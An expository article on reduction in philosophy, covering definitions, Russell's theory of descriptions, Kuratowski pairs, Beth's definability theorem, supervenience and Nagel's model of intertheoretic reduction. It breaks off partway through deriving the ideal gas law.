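# Reduction in philosophy: justifying a doubtful discourse by deriving its claims from a secure one

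## What reduction is meant to do

Reduction in philosophy is a procedure for justifying a doubtful body of claims. It involves defining the terms of those claims using terms that are not in doubt, then deducing the claims, or as many of them as matter, from claims that are already accepted. The word comes from the Latin *reducere*, "to bring back". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, saying that heat reduces to the energy of moving molecules implies that heat can be brought back to that energy and that the energy is more basic. Kim (1998), in *Reduction, problems of*, applies the term to objects, properties, concepts, laws and whole theories, and holds that a reduction shows them to be either absorbable into another domain or dispensable in favour of it.

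### A family with 1.8 children

Suppose a street has five households, with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 children. A council officer reports that the average family on the street has 1.8 children. Her report is true, and useful if the council is planning a school. But "the average family" has the same grammatical role as "the Okafor family" would, so the report seems to describe a particular family with 1.8 children, which no family could have. Anyone who took the grammar as a guide to what exists would have to add a sixth household to the street.

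A translation removes the oddity. The officer's sentence is true exactly when the total number of children divided by the number of households is 1.8, and here (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 9 / 5 = 1.8. The translation mentions households, children and some arithmetic, but doesn't contain the phrase "the average family". Someone who knows how many children each of the five households has and accepts the translation can deduce the officer's sentence without looking for anything else on the street. Similarly, "The average family here has more children than the average family on the next street" becomes a comparison of two quotients.

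Kennedy and Stanley's *What an Average Semantics Needs* gives the same kind of translation for "The average American has 2.3 children". The translation takes a function that assigns each American a number of children, sums its values over a set of Americans, and divides by the number of Americans in the set. Kennedy and Stanley derive this from the grammar of English, and on their account "the average American" refers to nobody. Collins, in *The Semantics and Ontology of The Average American*, disputes their account of the English phrase. But he agrees that positing the average American as an extra person would not help, since the sentence would then be false, if not gibberish, and that the actual Americans are enough to settle whether it is true. The dispute is about what the words encode, so someone who only wants to avoid positing the sixth household does not need to resolve it.

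Philosophers have also used the example in arguments about minds and numbers. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people who take the mind for a thing separate from the workings of the body make the same mistake as someone who takes "the Average Taxpayer" for a fellow citizen. Others have argued that if "the average American has 2.3 children" can be true although there is no average American, perhaps "2 + 2 = 4" can be true although there are no numbers. Kennedy and Stanley (2009), in *On 'Average'*, reply that the comparison works against this argument. Their translation removes the reference to an average American but still uses "2.3" as the name of a number, so it doesn't help someone who doubts that there are numbers.

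The average family is an easy case because nobody ever believed in it. People do believe in minds, numbers and moral obligations, and the translation of claims about them is disputed.

### Four doubtful discourses

Many philosophical problems begin from a contrast between a discourse that looks problematic and one that looks unproblematic, where a discourse is a set of concepts together with the claims people make with them. The unproblematic discourse can serve as the base, meaning that someone might try to justify the problematic one in its terms. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, describe this contrast in general terms and list four standard examples.

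The first is between mind and matter. A report of what somebody feels rests on a state that only that person can observe, so nobody else can check it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism*, Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, leading members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists between the wars, worried about the use of empathy as a method in the social sciences for this reason. In 1959 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave a different reason for doubt. Science was coming to treat organisms as physicochemical mechanisms, so sensations over and above the brain seemed unnecessary by Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more than one needs.

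In ethics, the contrast is between moral claims and factual descriptions. "Cruelty is wrong" does not seem to report anything that one could observe or measure. J. L. Mackie objected in 1977 that objective values would be "queer" things, which creatures in space and time could hardly come to know about. *Naturalism and Placement* (Leng 2016) compares this objection with a worry Paul Benacerraf raised about mathematics in 1973. Nobody has experienced the number seven, yet mathematicians seem to know a great deal about it. Claims about what people can see and touch raise no such puzzle, so the third contrast is between pure mathematics and empirical claims.

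The last contrast is between the unobservable and the observable. Two physicists might agree on every instrument reading and still disagree about which unobservable things explain the readings. Bertrand Russell considered inferring unobserved things from observed ones "a doubtful step". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constructions*, he advised avoiding this step wherever possible by building a substitute for the inferred thing out of things already known.

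These doubts differ in kind. Hardly anyone doubts the claims of mathematics, but it is unclear how anybody could know them. In ethics, it is also unclear whether there is anything to know. A discourse serves as the base for a reduction because someone finds it secure, and another person may find the same discourse doubtful. In the eighteenth century, Bishop Berkeley took his own ideas to be secure and the chair in front of him to be doubtful, so he reduced material objects to collections of ideas in minds. This reverses the usual roles of mind and matter, and it shows that reduction does not require the view that everything is physical.

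### What one can do about a doubtful discourse

One response is to deny the contrast between the doubtful discourse and the secure one. On this view, the supposedly doubtful discourse was never in trouble, and only seemed so because of a simplistic picture of how that part of our language works. Ordinary speakers will mostly welcome this response, but the philosopher must then explain what the simplistic picture was and why it misled so many people.

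A harsher response accepts the contrast and rejects the discourse, perhaps while admitting that it is useful. Hartry Field took this line on mathematics in 1980. Leng defends a related view, fictionalism, on which mathematical claims are not true at face value. This response still has to explain why the discourse is useful. Someone who rejected the officer's sentence as false because there is no such family would need to explain why it is such a good guide to the size of the school.

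One can also keep the discourse and accept that its subject matter is of its own kind. G. E. Moore held in 1903 that no one can define "good" in naturalistic terms, and he concluded that goodness is a property in its own right. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam later argued that since the sciences cannot do without mathematics, ordinary scientific standards of evidence support belief in mathematical objects as well as physical ones. David Enoch has modelled a defence of irreducible moral truths on their argument. This type of argument may not answer Benacerraf, since it gives a reason to believe in numbers but leaves it rather mysterious how anyone knows about them.

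Other philosophers reinterpret what the sentences are for. Expressivists about ethics hold that a person who calls cruelty wrong is voicing an attitude, not describing a fact, in which case there is no moral fact to account for. Huw Price has proposed extending this treatment to every discourse, so that each is judged by its own internal standards and none has the special role of matching reality. Leng objects that if every way of talking is judged only by its own standards, a defender of astronomy can tell an astrologer only that she prefers astronomy.

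The remaining response is to justify the doubtful discourse by appeal to the secure one, and reduction is the main way to do this. Butterfield and Gomes call this response "irenic", which fits because it grants that the doubter was right to ask for a justification and that the ordinary speaker was right to go on making the claims. Most reductionists are therefore realists about what they reduce. If thoughts reduce to brain states and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. The line between reducing a discourse and rejecting it is not perfectly sharp, since some philosophers also count replacing one theory with another as reduction, as when chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen.

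Leng, following Price, sorts the options more coarsely. A philosopher who wants to fit a troublesome truth into the scientific picture of the world can reduce it, expand the picture to admit it, or reject it. Leng counts expressivism as rejection because expressivists also deny that moral sentences are true at face value. If all three options fail, she thinks we must give up naturalism, at least as the view that all knowledge is fundamentally scientific. Reduction has an advantage over the other options because we can tell that it has failed if nobody produces definitions from which the claims follow.

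### The core notion and its two allowances

For Butterfield and Gomes, reduction aims to legitimise a discourse by showing that its claims are already part of the base. Since people state claims in language, the natural way to understand "part of" is "deducible from". Reduction therefore means defining the problematic concepts in terms of the unproblematic ones, so that one can derive the problematic claims from within the unproblematic discourse. Butterfield and Gomes use "definition" loosely, so a definition need not preserve a word's ordinary meaning.

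They allow the reducer to recover only "some favoured subset" of the problematic claims and to supplement the base with material from elsewhere. Carnap's early standard, from 1928, was stricter on the first point, since it required that *all* statements about an object be transformable into statements about other objects.

The example of the street with five households uses both allowances. The translation covers only sentences that ascribe a number to the average family. It does not cover "The average American drives a Ford", one of Collins's examples, because there is nothing to add up and divide. That sentence needs its own rule, perhaps one about the most common make of car. The officer also had to supplement the list of households and their children with arithmetic, since the list itself contains no division and no number 1.8.

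Hardly any reduction would succeed without the allowances, but they let some succeed too easily. A reducer who chose her favoured subset only after seeing what she could derive would be certain to succeed, and her success would mean little. The supplement may also be open to the same doubt that prompted the reduction. The best-known reductions of mathematics use logic or set theory as the base rather than experience. Someone who wonders how anybody could know about numbers without ever encountering one can fairly wonder the same about sets. Whether a reduction legitimises a discourse therefore depends on what the doubt was, as well as on whether the deduction succeeds.

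### Reduction and the ladder of the sciences

Kim notes that people sometimes use "reductionism" for the unity of science, the thesis that chemistry reduces to physics, biology to chemistry, psychology to biology, and so on. Butterfield and Gomes set this thesis aside, and they are right to, because it is a claim about all the sciences at once, whereas a reduction concerns one discourse and one base. One can hold that arithmetic reduces to set theory and have no opinion about whether biology reduces to chemistry. If one science failed to reduce to the one below it, the unity of science would be false, but every other reduction would be unaffected.

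The motives differ as well. People who want to reduce chemistry don't think it is disreputable. Even Carnap and Neurath, whose names often come up in connection with the ladder, wanted instead a common language for the sciences, free of terms for private experience, in which researchers from different fields could check one another's predictions. Neurath hoped that it would expose gaps and contradictions between disciplines and stop them from using two words for one thing. Carnap thought that language about objects in space and time was a strong candidate, but neither of them required it to be the language of physics.

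### Three standing objections

Any reduction may face one or more of three objections, which Butterfield and Gomes call faithlessness, plenitude and scarcity. The faithlessness objection is that the proposed definition distorts the concept, and that no other definition in the terms of the base would do better. The plenitude objection is that the base offers many equally good definitions, with only arbitrary reasons for choosing one of them. The scarcity objection is that the base does not offer even one.

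The reduction of the average family does fairly well. Scarcity is not a problem, because the definition takes one line. Collins would object that the translation is unfaithful, but only as an account of what the English phrase encodes. Plenitude comes closest to being a problem. If the officer had reported that the average family has "about two" children, both the mean of her five households (1.8) and the median (2) would have fitted, and no fact about the households would have determined which she meant. But the figure of 1.8 fits only the mean.

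## Defining the problematic concepts

To do for a whole discourse what the officer's translation did for the average family, a reducer needs a definition of each of its terms. The simplest kind is what logicians call an explicit definition. For a term F that applies to single things, it has the form

for every x, x is F if and only if φ(x),

where φ(x) is a condition on x written entirely in the terms of the base. Suppose the base for the street contains "child" and "lives in the same household as". Then for every x, x is an only child if and only if x is a child and no other child lives in the same household as x.

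Butterfield and Gomes point out that a definition of this form need only settle which things F applies to, given what the base terms apply to. F and φ may apply to different things in circumstances other than the ones under discussion. The definition may also differ from ordinary usage. For example, a girl whose grown-up brother has left home is an only child by the definition above, though few people would call her one.

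### Two tests for a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives two criteria that logicians apply to definitions. A definition meets the eliminability criterion if every formula containing the new term is provably equivalent, given the definition, to a formula without it. It meets the conservativeness criterion if every formula in the old vocabulary that we can prove using the definition was already provable without it.

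"Only child" passes both tests. We can replace it with its definition wherever it occurs, and nobody learns how many children live on the street by adopting the phrase. Now suppose someone stipulates that a number x is G if and only if x is greater than y and less than 10. Since 5 is greater than 4 and less than 10, 5 is G. But 5 is not greater than 6, so 5 is not G. The stray variable y produces a contradiction, from which classical logic allows us to prove anything, including that 0 = 1. The stipulation therefore fails the conservativeness test.

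Defining a name as *the* thing that satisfies some condition also requires a prior proof that exactly one thing satisfies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* applies this requirement to the ontological argument for the existence of God. In classical logic, one can define "God" as that than which nothing greater can be thought only if exactly one such being exists, so the definition can't be used to prove that there is one.

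Each test detects a different flaw in a reduction. If a term is not eliminable, some claims of the problematic discourse have no counterpart in the base. A definition that is not conservative adds new assumptions about the base while appearing only to explain a word. The same definition may pass with one base and fail with another.

### Translating whole sentences

In "The average family has 1.8 children", the phrase "the average family" cannot be explicitly defined as the name of a household, because no household has 1.8 children. It can be defined only by a rule for translating whole sentences in which it occurs. Such a rule is called a contextual definition.

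Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, called the method "paraphrasis". The nouns "obligation" and "right" look like names of things, but Bentham thought they named only "fictitious entities". *Bentham's Contextualism and Its Relation to Analytic Philosophy* (Bronzo, 2014) describes the procedure, which is to put the troublesome word into a complete sentence and then find another sentence with the same content whose principal word names something real. In Bentham's example, a man has an obligation to act in a certain way in so far as he faces pain, or the loss of pleasure, if he fails to. "I have an obligation to return your money" becomes, roughly, "I expect to suffer if I don't return your money", which contains neither "obligation" nor a synonym for it. The translation is hardly faithful, since a debtor who is certain that nobody will ever come for the money may still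 think he ought to pay, but the method does not depend on this example.

Bentham compared names of fictitious entities to paper money, which is harmless as long as one can exchange it for gold. Quinn argues in *Which comes first, Bentham's chicken of utility, or his egg of truth?* that Bentham also used paraphrasis to test statements about fictitious entities. Those that could be translated into statements capable of being true were good claims, and the others were nonsense.

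W. V. Quine credited Bentham with starting a revolution, continued by Gottlob Frege and Russell, in which the sentence replaced the word as the main vehicle of meaning. Bronzo accepts that Bentham anticipated contextual definition but denies that he anticipated Frege's principle that words have meaning only in the context of a sentence. Bentham thought a word that needs paraphrase only looks like a unit of meaning, while Frege thought ordinary words do contribute meanings of their own, though only as parts of sentences. This distinction matters for reduction because if Frege's principle and contextual definition were the same idea, every word would be as dispensable as Bentham thought "obligation" was.

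### The present King of France

The most famous use of contextual definition is Russell's analysis of phrases of the form "the so-and-so" in *On Denoting* (1905). His best-known example is "The present King of France is bald". France was a republic in 1905, so the phrase that looks like the subject of the sentence stands for nobody. In modern wording, Russell's analysis is as follows.

1. The grammar suggests a sentence of the form "a is bald", with "the present King of France" as the name a. Russell rejects this. On his view the phrase has no meaning by itself, and only whole sentences containing it do.
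2. "The" implies that there is such a person. So the analysis begins: there is an x such that x is now King of France.
3. "The" also implies that there is only one. So it continues: and for every y, if y is now King of France, then y is identical with x.
4. What remains is the predicate: and x is bald.

If K stands for "is now King of France" and B for "is bald", then "The present King of France is bald" becomes ∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx), where ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y". No part of the formula names a king. Nobody is now King of France, so the sentence is false, and we can see this without asking what "the present King of France" refers to.

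The denial of the sentence was a puzzle because a thing is either bald or not bald, yet the King of France would appear neither on a list of bald things nor on a list of things that are not bald. Russell answered that "The present King of France is not bald" has two readings. It could mean that there is exactly one King of France and he is not bald, which is false. Or it could mean that it is false that there is exactly one King of France and he is bald, which is true. Only the true reading is the denial of the original sentence, so the law that every statement or its denial is true survives.

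Russell rejected two rivals to his theory. Alexius Meinong had supposed that every denoting phrase stands for an object, even if the object lacks being. Russell replied that the round square would then be both round and not round. Frege would have assigned a conventional object, such as the empty class, to a phrase that otherwise denotes nothing. Russell thought that this led to no logical error but was plainly artificial. He admitted that his own analysis might seem "somewhat incredible", but defended it by its success with puzzles such as whether the present King of France is bald.

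The same method covers a good deal of mathematics. Russell's example is "m − n", which means the number that gives m when added to n. If the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, there is no such number as 3 − 5. An explicit definition would be illegitimate, since one cannot prove that the number exists. Under Russell's rule, every sentence still has a truth value. Both "3 − 5 is even" and "3 − 5 is odd" are false.

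A drawback of Russell's theory is that phrases such as "the present King of France" look like names but do not obey the logic of names. "The present King of France is not identical with himself" is true if "not" denies the whole sentence, since there is no such king. If the phrase were a name, it would follow that something is not identical with itself, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls Russell's theory a contextual *elimination* of these phrases rather than a contextual definition.

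### Constructing a substitute

Sometimes a reducer wants an object and not only a way of doing without one. In Russell's method of logical construction, the reducer lists the properties that the supposed object needs to have, then builds something that has them out of accepted materials.

The standard example is the ordered pair. On a map, the point (3, 5) differs from the point (5, 3), so order matters. It doesn't matter in a set, since {3, 5} and {5, 3} have the same members and are therefore the same set. What mathematicians need from the pair ⟨x, y⟩ is a single principle:

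⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v.

In 1921 Kazimierz Kuratowski proposed defining the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The point (3, 5) is then {{3}, {3, 5}}, and (5, 3) is {{5}, {3, 5}}, which is a different set.

We now prove the principle in general. If x = u and y = v, then {{x}, {x, y}} = {{u}, {u, v}}. For the other direction, suppose that these two sets are equal.

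- If x = y, the left-hand set is just {{x}}, whose only member is {x}. So {u} and {u, v} must both be {x}. Hence u and v are both x, and therefore x = u and y = v.
- If x ≠ y, the left-hand set contains a set with one member, {x}, and a set with two members, {x, y}. The right-hand set must do the same, so {u} = {x} and {u, v} = {x, y}. The former gives u = x. Then {x, v} = {x, y}, and since y is not x, y must be v.

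The definition has unwanted consequences, such as that 3 is a member of a member of the point (3, 5), which is not part of the ordinary idea of a pair. Defining the pair as {{y}, {x, y}} would satisfy the principle equally well, by the same proof with x and y exchanged. The definition is therefore open to the objections of both faithlessness and plenitude, but neither has troubled mathematicians. Quine held up the definition as a model for philosophy because it preserves the function of the old notion and discards the rest.

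An explicit definition classifies things that the base already contains and doesn't add any, so defining ordered pairs as sets requires a base that contains sets. Given two households a and b, set theory adds {a}, {a, b}, {{a}, {a, b}} and so on without end. Even with no ordinary objects, it gives the empty set, the set containing the empty set, and so on. Mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, adds fewer objects. If a and b have no smaller parts, it adds only the whole that they make up together, which gives three objects. That is too few for the four ordered pairs of a and b, counting ⟨a, a⟩ and ⟨b, b⟩. Set theory has enough objects, but someone who distrusts abstract objects may not want to accept sets just to have pairs.

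### What a definition owes to the old meaning

Reducers differ in how closely they try to keep to what a term already meant. Analysis is the most demanding approach because it is meant to give the existing concept. Its definitions must capture the term's sense as well as avoid counterexamples. "Water is H₂O" has no actual counterexamples and, on a widely held view, no possible ones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "H₂O" doesn't have the same sense as "water".

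An explication, in Rudolf Carnap's sense, has to preserve only the central uses of a term and may stipulate the rest. For example, the logician's "if" makes "If Paris is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5" true merely because Paris is not in Spain. That is odd as a report of English but useful in proofs. Brun (2016) argues that explication can be used in many kinds of philosophy, not only in Carnap's own projects. A construction need not match the word's meaning as closely, but the constructed object must be shown to have the wanted properties. The ordered pair, a construction, is usually counted as an explication too, so the categories overlap.

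The average family illustrates analysis, explication and construction. As an analysis, the officer's translation has to capture what English speakers mean, and Collins denies that it does. As an explication, it can use the mean even if speakers waver between the mean and the median. Someone who insisted on a construction could identify the average family with the set of the five households, and stipulate that this set "has n children" when the total number of children divided by five is n. The average family would then exist and have 1.8 children, but it would also, oddly, have five households as members.

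How faithful a definition must be to the original concept depends on the purpose of the reduction. If the aim is to show that we can know the old claims just by understanding them, a definition that merely picks out the right things is not enough, since we might have to discover that it picks them out. If the aim is to avoid believing in too many things, a substitute that serves the same purposes as the original concept may be enough.

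### Theft and honest toil

One could postulate pairs instead of defining them, by assuming that for any x and y there is a thing ⟨x, y⟩ and that the principle above holds of such things. In 1919 Russell said that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". The honest toil here is finding a definition and proving that the defined thing has the required properties.

The postulate fails the conservativeness test, which shows what the theft amounts to. Suppose the base implies that there are at least two households and nothing about pairs. The postulate then yields four distinct pairs, those four things yield sixteen pairs, and so on, so there must be infinitely many things. We can therefore prove new claims in the old vocabulary, such as "there are at least four things", which contains no word for pairs. Kuratowski's definition adds no such claim to set theory. But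 the axioms of set theory already assert that the sets exist, so a critic could say that the theft only happened earlier, once for everything.

Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley, whom Butterfield and Gomes quote, have called Russell's remark "one of the shoddiest slogans in philosophy". They complain that Russell originally aimed it, unfairly, at Richard Dedekind's treatment of continuity, and they think it presupposes that we already know what we want. Dedekind had to work hard to state exactly what a continuous line requires before any question of constructing one arose. This is a good objection to the suggestion that postulating is lazy, since few of the concepts that interest philosophers have a principle as easy to write down as the one for ordered pairs. But it is not an objection to Russell's demand for a proof, since a carefully formulated postulate may still be false.

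### Proving that no definition exists

A reducer who has failed to find a definition may still find one with more work. In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that no definition is possible.

Suppose a world contains just two households, the Okafors and the Lins, who live next door to each other. The base has one term, "lives next door to", and someone hopes to define "happy" in it. Her theory of happiness implies only that exactly one of the two households is happy. In one interpretation that satisfies the theory, the Okafors are happy and the Lins are not. In another, the Lins are happy and the Okafors are not. Both interpretations contain the same households with the same neighbours.

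If the theory yielded a definition, "x is happy if and only if φ(x)", φ would contain only "lives next door to" and logical words, so it would pick out the same households in both interpretations. But the happy households are different, so the definition would be false in at least one of them, and so the theory yields no such definition. Padoa's method in general is to find two interpretations that satisfy the theory and agree on the base but differ on the term in question. Adding "has a garden" to the base wouldn't by itself make "happy" definable, even if only the Okafors have a garden, because the theory would still allow either household to be the happy one.

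When no such pair of interpretations exists, fixing the base also fixes what the term applies to, and the theory *implicitly* defines the term. Beth's theorem states that in first-order logic, whenever a theory implicitly defines a term, an explicit definition of the term follows from the theory. In first-order logic, "every" and "some" range over things but not over properties of things, and every formula is finitely long. According to nLab's *Beth definability theorem*, Alfred Tarski dealt with one version of the question in 1935, and Evert Willem Beth proved the theorem for first-order logic in 1953.

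The proof of Beth's definability theorem depends on Craig interpolation. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Beth definability theorem* states that if one first-order formula implies another, then the first implies some formula that uses only their shared vocabulary and that implies the second.

1. Make a copy of T, called T*, by replacing F throughout with a new term F* and leaving the base terms alone. Since T fixes F, and T* fixes F* in just the same way, T and T* together imply that if c is F, then c is F*, where c is an arbitrary thing.
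2. A first-order proof uses only finitely many premises, so we can treat T and T* as single sentences. Rearranging, "T, and c is F" implies "if T*, then c is F*".
3. These two formulas have only the base terms and c in common. By interpolation there is a formula φ(c), in those terms alone, that lies between them.
4. So given T, if c is F then φ(c). And given T*, if φ(c) then c is F*. But T* is only T with a different label, so given T, if φ(c) then c is F.

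By the two halves of step 4, T implies that for every x, x is F if and only if φ(x). This is an explicit definition of F, though the proof sets no limit on the length of φ.

### Supervenience

Beth's theorem is a problem for anyone who wants one discourse to depend on another without being definable in it. Philosophers usually call such dependence "supervenience". Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, gives the standard definition, on which one family of properties supervenes on another if any two things that match in all the properties of the second family also match in all those of the first. For example, if two paintings are alike in every physical respect, either both are well composed or neither is. Being well composed therefore supervenes on the physical properties of paintings, though nobody expects to be able to define it in terms of patches of color.

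Supervenience guarantees a definition of a sort. We could write out the complete physical description of every well-composed painting and join the descriptions with "or", but the list may be infinite. In the 1970s and 1980s many philosophers took this to be the difference between dependence and reduction, and thought psychology might supervene on physics without reducing to it.

Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson pointed out in 1975 that this position is harder to maintain than it looks. Supervenience has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones, since no two actual paintings are exactly alike. Logicians make the idea precise by replacing possible cases with interpretations of a theory, so that supervenience means no two interpretations agree on the base terms and disagree on the others. Beth's theorem starts from this same assumption. It shows that the supervening terms have finite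 explicit definitions if the theory is first-order and all its models, the interpretations that make it true, count as possible cases. Butterfield complains that philosophers have mostly neglected this result.

The inference holds only if "agree" is read strictly. Butterfield's condition is that interpretations with the same structure on the base must have the same structure overall. On a loose reading, the example of the two households satisfies this condition, because the interpretation with happy Okafors has exactly the same structure as the one with happy Lins. Yet "happy" has no definition there. Hellman and Thompson's version, which Butterfield also reports, avoids the difficulty by requiring that interpretations identical on the base be identical in every respect.

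A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns *all* the models of a theory, and a philosopher who talks about possible worlds may care about only some of them. Suppose the models are queues of people and the only base term is "is ahead of". In any finite queue, the order settles who stands in an even-numbered place. But no first-order formula about who is ahead of whom defines "stands in an even-numbered place" for queues of every finite length. Beth's theorem does not apply, because a first-order theory that allows finite queues of every length also has infinite models. In some of these, part of the queue lies infinitely far from the front, and we can swap the odd and even places there so that they still alternate. The theorem requires the order to settle the even places in these queues too, although no such queue will ever form.

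Hellman and Thompson relied on a similar point. First-order theories that contain arithmetic have non-standard models, with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and we can reasonably exclude these from what is scientifically possible. If we do, there are clear cases of supervenience without definability. The ordinary numbers, with addition and multiplication, fix which sentences of arithmetic are true, but Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of numbers that code those sentences. Beth's theorem also fails in second-order logic, where "every" can range over properties.

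Butterfield accepts either of two replies in defence of supervenience. One is Hellman and Thompson's, that the possible cases do not include every model of a theory. The other is to grant that a definition exists but to reserve the word "reduction" for short, unified definitions. He remarks that if a definition of good composition may be a billion pages long, nobody can be sure that there isn't one. But a definition that nobody could write down or read would do little to reassure someone who doubted whether claims about composition were legitimate. The theorem also applies only if there is a first-order theory linking composition to paint, and no critic has ever produced one.

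## Deriving the problematic claims

A reducer who has defined the terms of a doubtful discourse still has to deduce its claims. Logicians use the notion of definitional extension for the case where she can deduce all of them. Here a theory is a set of sentences that contains everything deducible from it. Butterfield and Gomes call a theory a definitional extension of a base if someone can choose one definition for each of the theory's terms, add these definitions to the base, and deduce every sentence of the theory.

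A theory contains infinitely many sentences, but if they all follow from a few axioms, it is enough to deduce the axioms.

### "Before" and "at or before"

Here is a small reduction in full. The base is a theory about moments of time whose only term is "at or before", written ≤. It has three axioms, which hold for all moments x, y and z:

- x ≤ x.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.

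The theory to be reduced is about "strictly before", written <. It has two axioms. One is that < is irreflexive, which means that no moment is strictly before itself. The other is that < is transitive, which means that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. The reducer offers this definition:

x < y if and only if x ≤ y and x ≠ y.

Irreflexivity follows at once. If x < x, then by the definition x ≠ x, which is impossible.

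For transitivity, suppose that x < y and y < z. By the definition, x ≤ y and y ≤ z, so x ≤ z by the third axiom. We must also show that x ≠ z. Suppose that x = z. Then y ≤ z gives y ≤ x. Since x ≤ y, the second axiom gives x = y, which contradicts x < y. Hence x ≠ z, and therefore x < z.

The theory of < is thus a definitional extension of the theory of ≤. The choice of definition matters, because if the reducer had defined x < y as x ≤ y, the base would have implied that every moment is strictly before itself.

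We can also start from the theory of < and define ≤:

x ≤ y if and only if x < y or x = y.

We now deduce the three axioms for ≤.

- Since x = x, we have x ≤ x.
- Suppose that x ≤ y and y ≤ x, but x ≠ y. Then x < y and y < x, so x < x by transitivity, which contradicts irreflexivity. So x = y.
- Suppose that x ≤ y and y ≤ z. If x = y or y = z, then x ≤ z follows by substitution. Otherwise x < y and y < z, so x < z, and therefore x ≤ z.

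The definitions are also inverses of each other. If we define < from ≤ and then define "at or before" from this <, we get "either x ≤ y and x ≠ y, or x = y", which is equivalent to the original x ≤ y.

So each theory reduces to the other, and nothing in the proofs makes either of them more basic. This is unsurprising here, since both theories are about the same subject. Butterfield and Gomes report a stranger case, due to Hudetz. In four dimensions, Euclidean geometry and Minkowski geometry, the geometry of special relativity, can be formalised so that each is a definitional extension of the other, although we normally think they contradict each other. Both formalisations start from the theory of the real numbers, which is rich enough to rebuild either geometry. Since the definitions need not preserve the earlier meanings of the geometrical words, a successful deduction does not by itself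 show that two theories agree about anything.

### Restricting "every"

In a definitional extension, "every" ranges over the same things in the reduced theory as in the base. This is sometimes too rigid. Suppose we add to the theory of ≤ an axiom that there is no earliest moment, while a race official uses a theory in which the earliest moment is when the starting gun fires. Taken at face value, the two theories contradict each other, but the official only means to talk about moments from the gun onwards.

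Let the base contain a name, g, for the moment when the gun fires. We translate the official's "for every x, ..." as "for every x, if g ≤ x, then ...", and her "there is an x such that ..." as "there is an x such that g ≤ x and ...". Her claim that there is an earliest moment then becomes:

there is an x such that g ≤ x and, for every y, if g ≤ y, then x ≤ y.

The base implies this. Let x be g. Then g ≤ g by the first axiom, and it is trivial that if g ≤ y, then g ≤ y. The translations of the three axioms for ≤ also follow, since whatever holds of all moments holds of the moments from the gun onwards.

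Logicians call this kind of translation, which defines a theory's terms and may also restrict its quantifiers ("every" and "some"), a relative interpretation. The reducer must also prove that the restricted range contains something, because standard logic assumes that at least one thing exists. In this example, the range contains g.

A relative interpretation gives a doubter some reassurance, because it shows that the official's theory is consistent if the base is. If someone could deduce a contradiction from her theory, translating the proof line by line would yield a contradiction in the base. The translation restricts "every" to some of the objects in the base. Reductions of arithmetic to set theory usually need such a restriction, because only some sets serve as numbers. But under this restriction, the official can keep her first moment only if she gives up any claim that nothing at all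 came before it.

### Nagel's conditions

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, applied the idea of reduction by deduction to the sciences, most fully in a 1961 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* attributes two main conditions to him. Connectability requires bridge laws to link the two theories' vocabularies when the reduced theory has terms that the reducing theory lacks. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow from the reducing theory, the bridge laws and any auxiliary assumptions. A bridge law need not be an explicit definition, provided that it makes the deduction possible.

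These conditions are too easy to satisfy on their own. Someone could "reduce" economics to astronomy by adopting the bridge law "If the planets move in ellipses, then prices rise when supply falls". This sentence uses both vocabularies, and together with astronomy it implies a law of economics, but it gives no reason to believe that law. Nagel therefore added informal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required the theories and bridge laws to be well established and not arbitrarily chosen. The reducing theory should also suggest ways to develop the reduced science, and it should add to that science's laws or correct them. Butterfield and Gomes also attribute to him the condition that whatever defines a term should be reasonably short and unified, so that it can play a part in the reducing theory's explanations. They concede that this condition is vague.

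The informal conditions rest on Nagel's view that reduction is a kind of explanation. Like his contemporary Carl Hempel, he thought that to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws and particular circumstances. Someone who rejects this account of explanation can still require a reduction to contain a deduction, because a doubter wants to know whether the claims are true, and deducing them from true premises shows that they are.

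Nagel considered whether a bridge law states a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact. He ruled out a connection of meaning for temperature, since "temperature" does not mean "mean kinetic energy". van Riel notes that in 1970 Nagel also denied that bridge laws are arbitrary stipulations and treated them as empirical hypotheses. The definition of "strictly before" was different, because we could treat < as a new symbol and stipulate what it means. People already used the word "temperature", and measured temperature with thermometers, before anyone linked it to the motion of atoms, so the link is a claim that could be false.

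### One mole of argon

The usual example of Nagel's model is the derivation of the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, from Newton's mechanics. Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of its molecules, T its temperature in kelvins, and k Boltzmann's constant. Newton's mechanics can define pressure as force per unit area but has no term for temperature.

Argon is convenient because its molecules are single atoms. A cubical box with sides of length L contains N argon atoms, each of mass m. We assume that the atoms are points, exert no forces on one another, and bounce off the walls without losing speed.

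1. Suppose an atom moves towards the right-hand wall with speed u in that direction. It bounces back with the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mu.
2. Before it hits this wall again, it must cross the box and return, which takes a time of 2L/u.
3. Force is change in momentum per unit time, so on average the atom pushes on the wall with a force of 2mu ÷ (2L/u) = mu²/L.
4. Adding up the forces from all N atoms and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives P = Nm⟨u²⟩/V, where ⟨u²⟩ is the mean of u² over the atoms and V = L³.
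5. Let v be an atom's full speed. By Pythagoras' theorem, v² is the sum of the squares of its speeds in the three directions. If the atoms favour no direction, each of these squares has the same mean, so ⟨u²⟩ = ⟨v²⟩/3.

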